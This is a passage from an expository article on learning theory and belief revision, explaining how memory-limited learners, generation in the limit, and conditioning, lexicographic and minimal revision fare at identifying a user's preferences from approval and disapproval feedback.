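Recurrence also makes up for the missing fourth value in the smaller example. The learner starts with "speed only", moves to "care only" when it receives "careful", and then moves to "both" when it receives "fast". It loses any "fast" that came before the first "careful", just as the assistant trained only on June feedback lost the report from March, but on a recurring stream another "fast" always comes later and moves the learner to "both".

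The general theorem is that if a set of hypotheses is identifiable at all, some memory-limited learner identifies it on every recurring stream. A learner with the full record gains nothing from recurrence, because it can turn any complete stream into a recurring one by reading the first report, then the first two, then the first three, and so on. A developer who replays old feedback does much the same thing, but has to store that feedback.

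The theorem allows the learner to follow any rule, including rules that no computer could carry out. Lange and Grieser find a stricter limit for computer programs. They consider families in which a program can check whether a given observation belongs to a given hypothesis. On recurring streams of approvals, memory-limited programs identify exactly those families that a conservative program with the full record could identify. A conservative program never drops a guess that still fits every observation it has received. Some families can be identified by a program but not by a conservative one, because the two need different things from the tell-tales. For ordinary identification, it is enough that a program can list the members of each tell-tale, while a conservative learner needs a program that also stops when the list is complete.

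In this construction, the learner uses the name of its guess to store some earlier reports. It works through a list in which every hypothesis appears infinitely often, and its guess consists of a position on the list and a finite set of remembered reports. When a new report arrives, the learner provisionally adds it to the set, then checks whether the set contains the tell-tale of the current hypothesis and whether everything in the set fits that hypothesis. If either check fails, the learner keeps the report and moves to the next position. If both succeed, it stays where it is and keeps the report only if the report belongs to the tell-tale of some hypothesis up to that position.

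The learner can't stay at a wrong hypothesis forever. Once the tell-tale of that hypothesis is in the set, the true hypothesis can't be narrower than the wrong one, so the user approves of something the wrong one excludes. The learner may have already seen that approval without recording it in the notebook, but on a recurring stream it appears again and makes the learner move on. The learner may also pass the true hypothesis before it has collected the tell-tale, so each hypothesis has to appear on the list again and again. When the learner stops moving, only finitely many reports still qualify for the notebook, so the notebook stops growing and the name of the guess stops changing.

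All this assumes the learner starts from a fixed first guess. Lange and Grieser also consider systems that are already in use and start from the last guess they reached. With recurring approvals alone, a memory-limited program can identify a family from every possible starting guess exactly when no hypothesis in the family lies inside another. "Every job but one" is such a family. The learner guesses that job 1 is the exception until the user approves of it, then tries job 2, and so on. The list of guesses repeats every job infinitely often, so a learner that starts past the true exception will still reach it. But if "every job" is also a hypothesis, a learner that starts there under a locked guess will never leave it, because even a user who objects to job 7 gives only approvals that fit "every job".

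Disapprovals remove this difficulty if both approvals and disapprovals recur. A memory-limited program can then identify any family in which membership is checkable, from any starting guess. Whenever a report conflicts with its current guess, the program moves to the next hypothesis on the list that fits that report. Every wrong hypothesis conflicts with some report that will recur, and the true one conflicts with none. Without recurrence, memory-limited learners are still weaker than learners that keep the full record, even when they receive both kinds of report.

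Recurrence is a heavy burden on the people who give the feedback, because every observable truth about what they value has to come up again after any given date. The gaps between repetitions have no maximum length, so a learner might wait years for a lost approval to be repeated, and it can't tell when it has received all the feedback that will recur. Someone with only a thousand things to report, who gives ten reports a day, needs a hundred days to go through them once.

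Lange and Grieser motivate the assumption with the everyday experience that people mention really important information more than once. This seems right for frequent requests. A user who likes short emails will say so, or show it, week after week. It seems much less reliable for rare decisions, such as what to do in a medical emergency or how to divide an inheritance, where the user may state a wish once and reasonably expect the assistant to remember it. The assistant's own behaviour can also stop the evidence from returning. If it wrongly concludes that the user wants to be asked before it sends invoices, it may never again send one without asking, so the user gets no chance to approve of its doing so.

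### Storing a few reports or looking them up

If we can't make the stream repeat itself, we can give the learner more memory. Case and colleagues compare two ways to do this. A k-example-memory learner stores its latest guess and up to k past reports it chooses. Once it holds k reports, it has to drop one to keep another. A k-feedback learner stores only its guess, but each time a report arrives it may name k items and ask whether each has occurred before. With k = 0, both are ordinary memory-limited learners. Both models require only the guess to settle, so any stored reports may keep changing.

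For each kind of learner, every increase in k makes more sets of hypotheses identifiable. Case and colleagues show that each kind can identify some sets that the other can't.

The jobs example illustrates half of this. The learner can identify every hypothesis in the example by asking one question per report. When the user approves of being asked about job j, the learner asks whether job j has come up before and uses the answer to choose between "either way" and "ask first".

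Storing k examples doesn't help, whatever the value of k. After a locking sequence, the learner keeps guessing "no questions" while further approvals of jobs arrive, and nothing yet shows which job will matter. If a hundred new jobs are possible, the user might approve of any of 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of them, which is more than 10³⁰. With k = 10, there are only about 20 trillion ways to choose which of those jobs to store. The store may also hold older reports, but with enough new jobs the combinations always outnumber its possible contents, so two different combinations must leave the learner in the same state. If job j belongs to one of them and not the other, the user can next approve of being asked about job j, and the earlier proof then applies.

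The number of questions a learner needs depends on the family of hypotheses. If every hypothesis is infinite and a program can check what belongs to it, one question per report is enough to identify whatever a program could identify from the full record. For "every job but one", the learner guesses that job m is the exception and asks at each new report whether job m has ever come up. If it has, the learner moves to job m + 1. The question covers old approvals too, so the stream doesn't have to repeat them.

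In wider families, where a program can list what belongs to a hypothesis but can't always tell that something doesn't, each additional question increases what a learner can identify. Case and colleagues prove this with hypotheses built from packages, each with k + 2 key items. A user approves either of a base set that doesn't contain all the key items of any package, or of that base set plus one whole package. When a key item arrives, a learner with k + 1 questions can ask about the package's other key items and find out whether the user approves of them all. No learner with k questions can identify all these users, even if it may alternate forever among finitely many hypotheses, each with finitely many errors.

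The two kinds of memory also differ in what the developer has to keep. A developer who stores ten reports can delete the rest. Feedback queries need the whole archive, or at least a reliable way to check what was in it, although each query reads very little. They suit a developer who needs to limit searches of old feedback, but not one who has deleted it to protect users' privacy.

A learner with limited memory can still learn some large and natural families. A pattern is a string with gaps, such as "book a table at X for Y", and its pattern language contains every string made by filling those gaps. If a user approves of all requests that match at least one of at most k patterns, then for any fixed k a memory-limited learner can identify those requests.

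### Acceptable outputs without knowing the whole set

It might be enough for an assistant to produce only acceptable outputs, without identifying everything its user approves of. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan formalized this task in 2024 as generation in the limit. The learner receives examples from an unknown infinite set and must, after some finite time, produce only new members of that set. They proved that a learner that keeps every example it has seen can do this for any countable collection of infinite sets, although for most such collections no learner can identify which set the examples come from.

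Kleinberg and colleagues ask how much of this still holds when the learner forgets earlier examples. Their most extreme learner remembers nothing, not even its last guess, and responds to each example by proposing an infinite set as safe. Suppose a user accepts any meeting arranged at least ℓ days ahead, for some unknown ℓ. If the learner hears that five days' notice was fine, it can propose every notice period of five days or more. These are all safe because ℓ must be at most five, so the learner needs no earlier reports.

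Their main theorem extends this to every countable collection of infinite sets, provided no example appears infinitely often. The learner numbers the possible examples and lists the hypotheses as L₁, L₂, and so on. When example x arrives, the learner finds the intersection of those hypotheses among the first n that contain x. It uses the largest n, up to x's number, for which this intersection is infinite, and proposes that intersection.

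If the true hypothesis is L_z and the learner uses an n of at least z, it proposes the common part of a set of hypotheses that includes L_z, so everything in the proposal is acceptable. The learner can go wrong only if the example x is smaller than z or if including the hypotheses up to L_z would have left a finite common part containing x. The first z hypotheses have only finitely many finite common parts, so only finitely many examples can cause an error. Each of these examples appears only finitely often, and every proposal after the last such appearance is safe.

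In the jobs example, when the learner receives the user's approval of a high-numbered job, it proposes ordinary jobs but omits any low-numbered job that an early hypothesis on the list forbids, unless that job is the one just approved. If the user wants to be asked about invoices, the learner will eventually stop proposing to send them, without ever determining whether this was necessary.

Repetition in the stream repairs identification for a learner that remembers its last guess, but it can prevent a learner with no memory from generating safely. A learner with no memory always responds to the same example in the same way, so if an example misleads it, it repeats the mistake every time that example returns. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if repetition is unrestricted, generation without memory is possible only when each example on its own guarantees an infinite safe set. The meetings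 example meets this condition, but the jobs example doesn't, because for every other job, some user approves of the job just mentioned but not of that one. In the jobs example, a recurring stream therefore makes identification possible for a learner that remembers its last guess, while a learner with no memory can't even generate safely.

The learner also has to propose whole sets. If it had to name one new item at a time, it would fail for every infinite set, because it couldn't tell whether the item had already appeared. This limit matters less for an assistant, which may often repeat something the user has already approved.

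A safe proposal may still leave out most of what the user would like. Kleinberg and colleagues measure the share of the true set that a proposal covers, with the items in a fixed order. They find that a learner with bounded memory cannot guarantee any positive share for arbitrary countable collections. For k hypotheses, the most a learner without memory can guarantee is a share of 1 / C(k − 1, ⌊(k − 1)/2⌋), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With eleven hypotheses, that share is 1/252.

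| What the learner keeps | Share it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/252 |
| The last million examples | 1/252 |
| Three examples of its own choice | at least 1/35 |
| Nine examples of its own choice | all |

These measures are generous, because they require only that proposals of that size keep occurring, and they count the share at the points in the order where it looks best. They still show a difference between keeping recent examples and choosing which to keep. A window of recent examples, however long, is no better in the worst case than no memory, because the stream can space the informative examples so far apart that the window never holds two of them. A learner that chooses what to keep can hold on to examples that ruled out a hypothesis, and each one it keeps makes the problem smaller by at least one hypothesis. Developers who can store only a little feedback might therefore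 do better to keep a few reports that ruled out a hypothesis than all the reports from the last month.

Generation suits an assistant that chooses its own outputs, since it can avoid doubtful cases. It doesn't help when the user asks for something specific. If the user says "send the invoices every month from now on" and a doubtful case comes up, the assistant needs to know whether that case is acceptable, which it can't tell from a long list of other acceptable jobs.

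Kleinberg and colleagues propose a goal between the two, approximate identification, in which the final guess may differ from the truth in finitely many items. A learner that remembers only its last guess can achieve this for every finite collection of infinite sets, on any complete stream. It lists narrower hypotheses first, ignoring finite differences. It keeps its guess while the reports fit and otherwise moves to the next hypothesis on the list. In their three-hypothesis example, this goal doesn't distinguish between "speed only", "care only" and "both", because they differ in at most two items and any of them counts as correct. In the jobs example, a learner that always guessed "no questions" would also meet the goal, but it would send the invoices of a user who had wanted to be asked first.

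## Revision methods that discard data but keep what the data ruled out

In the jobs example, a learner that keeps a plausibility order can record the approval of job j lower in the order while "no questions" stays at the top. It can still discard each report after reading it.

Baltag and colleagues study two well-known ways of revising such a ranking. Conditioning deletes every hypothesis that the new report contradicts and leaves the others in their old order. Lexicographic revision keeps every hypothesis but moves those that fit the report above those that don't, keeping the old order within each group.

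The table shows what happens when the assistant from the first example hears "fast" in March and "careful" in June.

| | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | speed only, care only, both | speed only, care only, both |
| After "fast" | speed only, both | speed only, both, care only |
| After "careful" | both | both, care only, speed only |

Both methods end on "both", because the March report deleted or demoted "care only" without changing the guess.

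Lexicographic revision orders any two hypotheses by the latest report that fits only one of them, ranking the one that fits higher. If there has been no such report, they keep their starting order. So if the user keeps alternating between mentioning fast work and careful work, "both" will stay the top guess while "speed only" and "care only" keep swapping places below it.

As long as every report is true, the two methods make the same guess. Conditioning deletes any hypothesis that conflicts with a report, and lexicographic revision ranks it below every hypothesis that fits all the reports. Both methods therefore guess the hypothesis that started highest among those that fit the whole record. Gierasimczuk (2010), in *Knowing One's Limits*, a thesis containing earlier versions of many of these results, calls conditioning "the ultimate way to memorize things", because nothing can reverse a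 deletion.

### The same guess with different rankings below it

Suppose the user also approves of routine tasks under all three hypotheses, so a report of "routine" doesn't favour any of them. Two assistants use lexicographic revision and start from the same order. In March, the first hears "fast" and the second hears "routine". In June, both hear "careful". This example is from Baltag and colleagues, with the names changed.

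| March report | Ranking after March | Ranking after "careful" in June |
|---|---|---|
| "fast" | speed only, both, care only | both, care only, speed only |
| "routine" | speed only, care only, both | care only, both, speed only |

Both assistants believe "speed only" at the end of March. They then hear the same report, and one concludes "both" while the other concludes "care only".

Baltag and colleagues use the example to distinguish two properties. A revision method is history-independent if its next ranking depends only on its present ranking and the new report. Any method that applies one fixed rule to each report in turn has this property. A learner is memory-free, their term for memory-limited, if its next guess depends only on its present guess and the new report. Lexicographic revision is history-independent, but the learner it produces is not memory-free, since the two assistants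 have the same guess in March but different guesses in June.

The difference matters when a developer moves an assistant to a new system. If the developer copies only the assistant's current account of the user's values, the new system starts with "speed only" and a default ranking below it. Its behavior would look the same in March, but it might well misjudge what the user wants in June.

Conditioning also solves the problem of the four histories and three guesses. If the assistant has heard neither "fast" nor "careful", all three hypotheses remain. After "fast" alone, "speed only" and "both" remain. After "careful" alone, "care only" and "both" remain. After both reports, only "both" remains. These are four different states, even though the learner never has more than three guesses.

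In the jobs example, the starting order can put "no questions" first, then all the "ask first" hypotheses, then all the "either way" ones. When the user approves of sending invoices, conditioning keeps the guess "no questions" but deletes "ask first on invoices". If the user later approves of being asked about invoices, only "either way on invoices" still fits, and the learner guesses it. Without the earlier approval, "ask first on invoices" would also have remained, and it ranks higher. This learner needs to see the approval of sending invoices only once, whereas a memory-limited learner needs to see it again.

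### Why both methods are universal

A revision method is universal if, for every identifiable set of hypotheses, there is a starting order from which the method can identify every hypothesis in the set. Baltag and colleagues prove that conditioning and lexicographic revision are both universal. A learner can therefore delete each report after revising its ranking and still identify whatever a learner with the full record could. This holds even if the stream reports each truth only once. The learner needs a suitable starting order, and most of the proof consists of constructing one.

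Angluin's theorem gives a finite tell-tale D(h) for each hypothesis h. It is not always possible to rank every h above all other hypotheses that fit D(h), so that h leads as soon as its tell-tale has appeared. Suppose that one hypothesis is "approves of fast work and cheap work", another is "approves of fast work and thorough work", and no other hypothesis is narrower than either. The single report "fast" is then a tell-tale for each, and both hypotheses fit it, so each would have to rank above the other.

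Baltag and colleagues remove the conflict by enlarging the tell-tales. They number the hypotheses h₁, h₂, and so on. For each hₙ, they find the earlier hypotheses that fit D(hₙ) but make false some observation that is true under hₙ, and they add one such observation to D(hₙ) for each of them. The enlarged tell-tale D′(hₙ) is still finite because only n − 1 hypotheses come before hₙ. In the example, if the fast and cheap hypothesis comes first, the tell-tale of the other grows to "fast" and "thorough". The first hypothesis no longer fits that tell-tale, so the only remaining requirement is that the first rank above the second.

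The ranking rule is that h ranks above g whenever g fits D′(h). Gierasimczuk states it correctly, but the two hypotheses are swapped in the 2019 article. One still has to show that the rule never produces a cycle, with a above b, b above c, and so on back to a. Suppose it did, and take the shortest such cycle.

- If everything true under one member is also true under the next, the next member fits every tell-tale that the first one fits. One can then leave the first out and get a shorter circle, unless the circle has only two members. In that case, the narrower of the two fits the tell-tale of the broader, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids.
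- Otherwise, each member makes some observation true that the next makes false. The next member still fits the enlarged tell-tale, so it can't come earlier in the numbering, because the added observations would have excluded it. The numbers therefore rise at every step, which is impossible in a circle.

The rule may leave some pairs of hypotheses unranked, and any consistent way of ordering them will do. Suppose h is true. A complete stream eventually contains every observation in D′(h). From then on, every other hypothesis that conditioning hasn't deleted fits D′(h) and so ranks below h. No true report can delete h, so h stays at the top. When all reports are true, lexicographic revision makes the same guesses as conditioning, so it also succeeds.

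The theorem establishes that a suitable order exists, but a developer may be unable to write it down. Baltag and colleagues put no computational limits on the learner, and the construction uses the tell-tales of all the hypotheses, which a program may be unable to list.

### What the starting order has to do

For the three hypotheses about fast and careful work, the construction requires only that "both" come last, because "both" fits the tell-tales of the other two. Baccini, Christoff and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?*, determine exactly which starting orders work. Each hypothesis h must have a finite set of observations, all true under h, such that every other hypothesis that fits them ranks strictly below h. They prove that the same condition applies to conditioning and lexicographic revision. Counting ties, three of the 13 possible rankings of the three hypotheses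 meet the condition. All three put "both" last, with "speed only" first, "care only" first, or the two tied.

When users report only approvals, a good starting order puts first the hypotheses on which they approve of no more than the evidence requires. In the jobs example, the assistant has to presume that a user who approves of being asked about invoices doesn't want it to send them unasked. That is also the cautious choice, but only by coincidence. If users instead report only objections, as they might through a complaints form, the narrower hypotheses are the ones with fewer objections, so the learner has to presume that the user objects to nothing beyond the complaints so far. The order it needs for identification then puts the most permissive hypotheses first, and an assistant that acted on its current guess would do everything that nobody had yet complained about.

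Some sets of hypotheses need a starting order with no top. In the meetings example, the learner hears only of acceptances, and each hypothesis is a minimum notice of ℓ days. A larger ℓ is a narrower hypothesis, so ℓ = 6 has to rank above ℓ = 5, ℓ = 7 above ℓ = 6, and so on without end. The learner therefore has no guess until the first report. When it hears that five days' notice was fine, it deletes every ℓ above 5, which leaves ℓ = 5 at the top.

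Much of the belief-revision literature rules out such orders by assuming that a ranking contains no endless sequence of ever more plausible hypotheses, so that there is always a most plausible one. Baltag and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, no conservative method is universal. Conditioning and lexicographic revision are both conservative, since they keep their current guess when it fits the new report. If the starting order for the meetings has ℓ = 5 at the top and the user needs eight days, every meeting the user accepts also fits ℓ = 5, so a conservative learner never gives up its first guess. Any other hypothesis at the top would cause the same failure for a user who needs one more day than it specifies.

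A developer can avoid this failure by assuming that nobody needs more than 365 days' notice and ranking ℓ = 365 first. Any ranking of finitely many hypotheses has a first element, and ranking narrower hypotheses above broader ones is enough to make both methods work.

Disapprovals make the starting order much less important. If the negation of every observation is also an observation, both methods succeed from any strict order that places only finitely many hypotheses above each one. Every hypothesis ranked above the true one disagrees with it about some observation. The user eventually reports the truth about that observation, and the method then deletes the false hypothesis or moves it below the true one. *Keep Changing Your Beliefs, Aiming for the Truth* (Baltag and Smets, 2011) states that if the set of hypotheses is also finite, any starting order works, even one with ties. A single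 thumbs-down on careful work is then enough to displace the hypothesis "both" if it started at the top.

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, simulated both methods on random sets of about five hypotheses and twelve observations, with random starting orders. On true reports, conditioning found the right hypothesis in 94–98% of tests and lexicographic revision in 97–99%. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk attribute the failures to unidentifiable sets among the random ones, but bad starting orders may well have caused more of them. If each observation were true under each hypothesis with probability one half, the chance that a given rival makes true every observation the right hypothesis does would be (3/4)¹², or about 3%. With four rivals, each as likely to start above the right hypothesis as below it, such a rival would start above it in about 6% of tests.

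### What one false report does

The proofs so far assume that every report is true. Baltag and colleagues also allow false reports, provided that every observation has a negation and the stream is fair. A stream is fair for a hypothesis h if it is complete for h, contains only finitely many reports that are false under h, and later reports the negation of each false one.

The next table again shows a user who wants only speed and approves a careful draft by accident, but this user then rejects the next careful one.

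| Report | Conditioning | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | speed only, care only, both | speed only, care only, both |
| Approves of fast work | speed only, both | speed only, both, care only |
| Approves of careful work (a slip) | both | both, care only, speed only |
| Disapproves of careful work | no hypotheses left | speed only, both, care only |

Because of the slip, conditioning deletes the true hypothesis, and the correction then deletes the last one remaining. Every corrected error empties the list, because no hypothesis fits both a report and its negation. The developer can at least see from the empty list that something has gone wrong. If the user had never corrected the slip, the learner would have stayed with "both", with no sign of trouble. Baccini and colleagues point out that no starting order can prevent the loss of the true hypothesis, since a false report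 removes it wherever it ranks.

Lexicographic revision recovers completely from the slip. If two hypotheses disagree about careful work, the later correction fits only one of them, so the slip no longer affects their order. If they agree about careful work, the slip never affected their order. The ranking is therefore exactly what it would have been without the slip, no matter how many other reports came between the slip and the correction.

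After the last correction, the learner is in the same state as one that heard only the true reports. Baltag and colleagues conclude that lexicographic revision is universal on fair streams for sets of hypotheses in which every observation has a negation. Baccini and colleagues add that the starting orders that work on fair streams are those that work when every report is true.

Without the requirement that corrections come later, even a learner with a perfect record of the user's reports might not be able to identify the user's values. Suppose a user disapproves of careful work in January, approves of it in March, and never mentions it again. The user might want only speed and have made a mistake in March, or might approve of both speed and care and have made a mistake in January. The two reports are the same in either case. The definition of a fair stream resolves the ambiguity by requiring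 the last report on each subject to be true, and lexicographic revision always accepts the last report.

The assumption that users make only finitely many errors is much harder to defend. If a user keeps pressing the wrong button one time in a hundred, lexicographic revision changes its guess to fit each error and changes it back at the next correction. The guess is right most of the time but never stops changing.

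Baltag and Smets base the choice between the two methods on how far the learner trusts the source. Conditioning suits a source that is guaranteed to be right, while lexicographic revision suits one that the learner trusts strongly but not absolutely. Minimal revision, which promotes only the most plausible of the hypotheses that fit the report, reflects the least trust of the three. Clicks and ratings from real users cannot be guaranteed to be right. A learner could use different methods for different sources, such as conditioning for a signed instruction and lexicographic revision for a thumbs-up, but Gierasimczuk leaves such mixtures to future work.

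The learner can also introduce errors itself by reading more into a report than it contains, a case Papadamos and Gierasimczuk model. For example, a user might approve of a quick summary, and the assistant might take this as approval of quick work on contracts too. Even though the user told the truth, a conditioning learner would then delete the true hypothesis. Lexicographic revision remains universal if the learner misreads only finitely many reports and then receives a full stream that is sound and complete.

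A developer might try to protect a learner from mistaken reports by making it ignore each report until someone has repeated it. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk study this as a form of confirmation bias and show that it makes each method weaker. If every truth appears exactly once in the stream, such a learner never revises anything. A stream in which truths recur solves the problem, so the safeguard brings back the need for repetition that the ranking had removed.

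### How large the ranking gets

A ranking can take far more space to store than a guess. Suppose there are ten kinds of work and the user may approve or disapprove of each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. There are 1,024! ways to rank them without ties, so storing an arbitrary ranking takes log₂(1,024!) bits, or about 8,769, while storing only the guess takes 10. Conditioning takes less space than a full ranking if the starting order is fixed, because the learner has to record only whether each hypothesis has survived.

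| Kinds of work | Hypotheses | Guess only | Survivors of conditioning | Arbitrary strict ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 bits | 1,024 bits | 8,769 bits |
| 20 | about 1 million | 20 bits | about 1 million bits | about 19 million bits |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 30 bits | about 1 billion bits | about 31 billion bits |

A ranking for ten kinds of work takes about 1,100 bytes, which a modern computer can easily store, but each additional kind more than doubles the size. In *Representing states in iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2023) criticizes most research on belief revision for neglecting this growth and concentrating on how rankings should change. Liberatore compares four common ways of storing a ranking and finds that the most compact is a list of lexicographic revisions, where the learner stores past reports in order and works out the ranking from them when needed.

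Such a list can be very short. Suppose all 1,024 hypotheses start out tied and the user gives one verdict on each of the ten kinds of work. The latest verdict divides the hypotheses into a higher and a lower half, the one before it divides each half again, and so on until all 1,024 are in strict order. These ten reports are enough to represent the whole ranking. If every report is a verdict on a single kind of work, the list never needs more than ten entries, because a new verdict on, say, careful work makes the old one irrelevant. The latest verdict on each kind and the order they came in fit into 33 bits.

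This saves space by going back to storing feedback, so a developer who promised to delete users' reports would still have each user's latest report on every subject and the order of those reports. *Can we forget how we learned?* (2024) studies when a learner can drop the oldest revision from such a list without changing the ranking it represents. For example, the learner can drop a mistake that the user has since corrected.

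A learner that stores only the surviving hypotheses may still keep a complete record of the reports it deleted. In the jobs example, each approval of a job deletes the matching "ask first" hypothesis. As long as the guess is "no questions", anyone who can see which hypotheses are missing can work out every job the user has approved, so deleting the reports saves no space and doesn't protect privacy. In the meetings example, however, the survivors are always the values of ℓ from zero up to the shortest notice the user has accepted, so the learner can replace years of reports with that one number.

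## Revision methods that let new evidence displace old

Conditioning and lexicographic revision can change the ranking even when a report only confirms the learner's current guess, as the report "fast" did in March. The standard postulates require the learner to give up no more than necessary. A strict reading of them suggests that it should have left the ranking alone, since it already believed that the user approved of fast work.

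In 1993 the computer scientist Craig Boutilier proposed minimal revision, a method that follows this ideal closely. The learner finds the most plausible hypotheses that fit the new report, moves them to the top of its ranking, and keeps the others in their old order. If every hypothesis already at the top fits the report, the ranking stays the same. The ranking also determines what the learner would believe after a different report, and Baccini and colleagues explain that minimal revision preserves as many of these conditional beliefs as possible.

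Revising beliefs as little as possible may seem reasonable without leading to the truth. On a Carnegie Mellon University web page about his research, the philosopher Kevin Kelly finds it astounding that nobody had asked whether proposed rules for rational belief revision were good at finding true beliefs. He took up the question in two papers, from 1998 and 1999, which examine rules by Wolfgang Spohn, Boutilier, Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, and others. A rule's details strongly affected how much it could learn. Rules that kept strictly to minimal change had what Kelly called inductive amnesia, meaning that they could predict future observations only if they failed to remember past ones. According to Baccini and colleagues, minimal revision fails even the least complex problems in Kelly's setting.

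### Two reports that never add up

Minimal revision can fail with only the three hypotheses about fast and careful work, as when the user approves of both kinds of work and keeps mentioning them in turn.

| Report | Minimal revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Start | speed only, care only, both | speed only, care only, both |
| "fast" | speed only, care only, both | speed only, both, care only |
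| "careful" | care only, speed only, both | both, care only, speed only |
| "fast" | speed only, care only, both | both, speed only, care only |
| "careful" | care only, speed only, both | both, care only, speed only |

Under minimal revision, "both" stays at the bottom of the ranking. Each report fits one of the narrower hypotheses, which ranks higher, so the learner switches between "speed only" and "care only" forever. If the user never mentions speed again after March, the learner stays on "care only".

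Minimal revision fails from all 13 possible starting rankings, whereas conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed from three of them. Under all three methods, "both" has to start below the two narrower hypotheses, but minimal revision never moves it up from there.

Gierasimczuk says the weakness arises because minimal revision ignores information that the learner already believes. The learner also stops believing some of the reports it has heard, even though all of them were true. After the June report, it believes "care only", which implies that the user doesn't approve of fast work.

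Minimal revision fails in this example because of its revision rule, not a lack of storage. Its ranking ends up recording only which of the two reports came last. An earlier example showed that a learner that stores only one guess can identify all three hypotheses with a better rule. A recurring stream doesn't help minimal revision either, since the repeated reports are what make it switch between the wrong guesses.

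Baccini and colleagues prove that, with finitely many hypotheses and no ties in the starting order, minimal revision works exactly when each hypothesis is the highest-ranked one that fits some single observation. Conditioning and lexicographic revision can instead combine several observations, as "both" requires.

### Remembering the past or predicting the future

Inductive amnesia is easiest to see when reports arrive in a fixed order and never return. In an example that isn't Kelly's, an assistant finds out every day whether its user wanted a fast draft or a careful one. The user wants fast drafts every day with at most two exceptions, and each possible choice of exceptions is a hypothesis. A learner with the full record can guess that it has already seen every exception, and it will revise that guess at most twice.

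Suppose a learner that uses minimal revision treats hypotheses with fewer exceptions as more plausible. It starts with "no exceptions", meaning that the user always wants fast drafts. On day 3 the user wants a careful draft, so the learner moves to the most plausible hypothesis that includes this exception, "day 3 only". On day 8 the user wants another careful draft. The learner moves to "day 8 only", because this is the hypothesis with the fewest exceptions that includes day 8. It correctly predicts that all further drafts should be fast, but it believes that the user wanted a fast draft on day 3. No later evidence will correct this error, because day 3 never comes up again.

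If all the hypotheses start out tied, the learner remembers everything. After each report, the top group contains exactly the hypotheses that fit all the reports so far. But until the user has used up both exceptions, that group includes hypotheses with an exception tomorrow, so the learner never predicts that a run of fast drafts will continue.

No other starting order lets minimal revision identify every hypothesis in this example.

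1. If the user has wanted only fast drafts, a successful learner must at some point have "no exceptions" alone at the top. Suppose this happens by day 20. From then on, further reports of fast drafts leave the ranking unchanged.
2. Now suppose the only exception is day 80. On that day the learner moves the most plausible hypotheses with an exception on day 80 to the top. All later reports are "fast", and they fit "day 80 only" and "days 30 and 80" equally well. To succeed, the learner must already have ranked "day 80 only" strictly higher.
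3. Finally, suppose the exceptions are days 30 and 80. After day 30 the learner has "day 30 only" at the top, perhaps tied with a few pairs. On day 80 it moves to "day 80 only" and stays there, because every later report fits.

The third step assumes that "days 30 and 80" isn't one of the tied pairs. Only finitely many pairs can be tied, because otherwise the learner would never settle on "day 30 only" for a user with that single exception. If "days 30 and 80" is tied, the same failure occurs with a second exception on some later day.

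Conditioning has no such difficulty when hypotheses with fewer exceptions are ranked first. The report from day 3 deletes "day 8 only", so after day 8 the highest-ranked remaining hypothesis is "days 3 and 8".

### Where minimal revision succeeds

Minimal revision can combine evidence when hypotheses are tied. Suppose a user accepts calls on exactly two consecutive days of an endless calendar, and the learner has to find out which two, starting with all hypotheses tied. If the user says day 5 is fine, "days 4 and 5" and "days 5 and 6" move to the top together. If the user then says day 6 is fine, only "days 5 and 6" of those two still fits, so it moves ahead alone.

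Baccini and colleagues prove that this works for every finitely identifiable set of hypotheses, meaning one where a learner can wait for enough evidence, make a single guess and be certain that it is right. Each hypothesis then has a finite set of observations that are true together only under that hypothesis. This requirement is stronger than Angluin's, since an ordinary tell-tale may also fit broader hypotheses.

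The proof depends on starting with all hypotheses tied. The true hypothesis starts in the top group and stays there because it fits every true report. A rival falls behind as soon as a report contradicts it, and it can't catch up, because any true report that fits the rival also fits the true hypothesis. Minimal revision therefore has the same top group as conditioning. After enough reports, only the true hypothesis is left in that group.

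Identifying values doesn't always require certainty. If the only hypotheses are "speed only" and "both", minimal revision can start with "speed only" and move to "both" when it receives "careful" as evidence. It reaches the correct hypothesis in either case, even though no finite number of approvals of fast work could prove "speed only". The method fails if "care only" is added, because "care only" is a narrower explanation of "careful" than "both" is.

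Disapprovals also help if there are finitely many hypotheses, because one report against each rival is enough to single out the true one. The set of hypotheses is then finitely identifiable, so a learner that starts with all of them tied will succeed.

With disapprovals, conditioning and lexicographic revision can start from any ranking, but minimal revision still depends on the starting order. For the three hypotheses about fast and careful work, it succeeds from eight of the 13 rankings. The five failures include every ranking that puts "both" last, and those are the only rankings from which conditioning and lexicographic revision succeed when users give only approvals. A developer who added a thumbs-down button to an approval-only system and switched it to minimal revision would therefore have to change the starting order too.

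If "neither" is also a hypothesis, the only one of the 75 possible rankings that works is a tie among all four hypotheses. The developer then can't build in any initial preference, even a cautious one. For example, if "both" and "neither" start above "speed only", a user who wants only speed can't correct the order, because approval of fast work also fits "both" and disapproval of careful work also fits "neither".

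With infinitely many hypotheses, disapprovals may not be enough to identify the user's values. Gierasimczuk's example can be restated with an endless numbered list of acts. The user may approve of everything, nothing, only the first n acts, or everything except the first n, for any n. Suppose some hypothesis ranks below both "everything" and "nothing". Every approval fits "everything" and every disapproval fits "nothing", so the lower hypothesis never reaches the top.

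If no hypothesis ranks below both "everything" and "nothing", the learner can't identify whichever of the two ranks lower. If that is "everything", all the hypotheses of the form "only the first n acts" rank at least as high. Infinitely many of them fit any approval, so the learner never gets "everything" to the top alone. The same argument works for "nothing", with disapprovals and the hypotheses that exclude the first n acts. If the two are tied, either argument applies. Baccini and colleagues leave open exactly which infinite sets minimal revision can identify.

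### How often it fails on random problems

Papadamos and Gierasimczuk also simulated minimal revision on the same kind of random problem, with about five hypotheses and twelve observations. They ran 200 tests in each series and gave each learner a true and complete sequence two to four reports longer than the number of observations. Minimal revision found the right hypothesis in 77–82% of tests, compared with at least 94% for the other two methods.

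A rough calculation shows why minimal revision did so well despite its limits. Suppose there are no ties, and each observation is true under each hypothesis with probability one half. If r rivals start above the true hypothesis, the learner needs an observation that is true under that hypothesis and false under all r rivals. Each observation meets this requirement with probability 1/2ʳ⁺¹, so the chance that none of the twelve does is

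(1 − 1/2ʳ⁺¹)¹².

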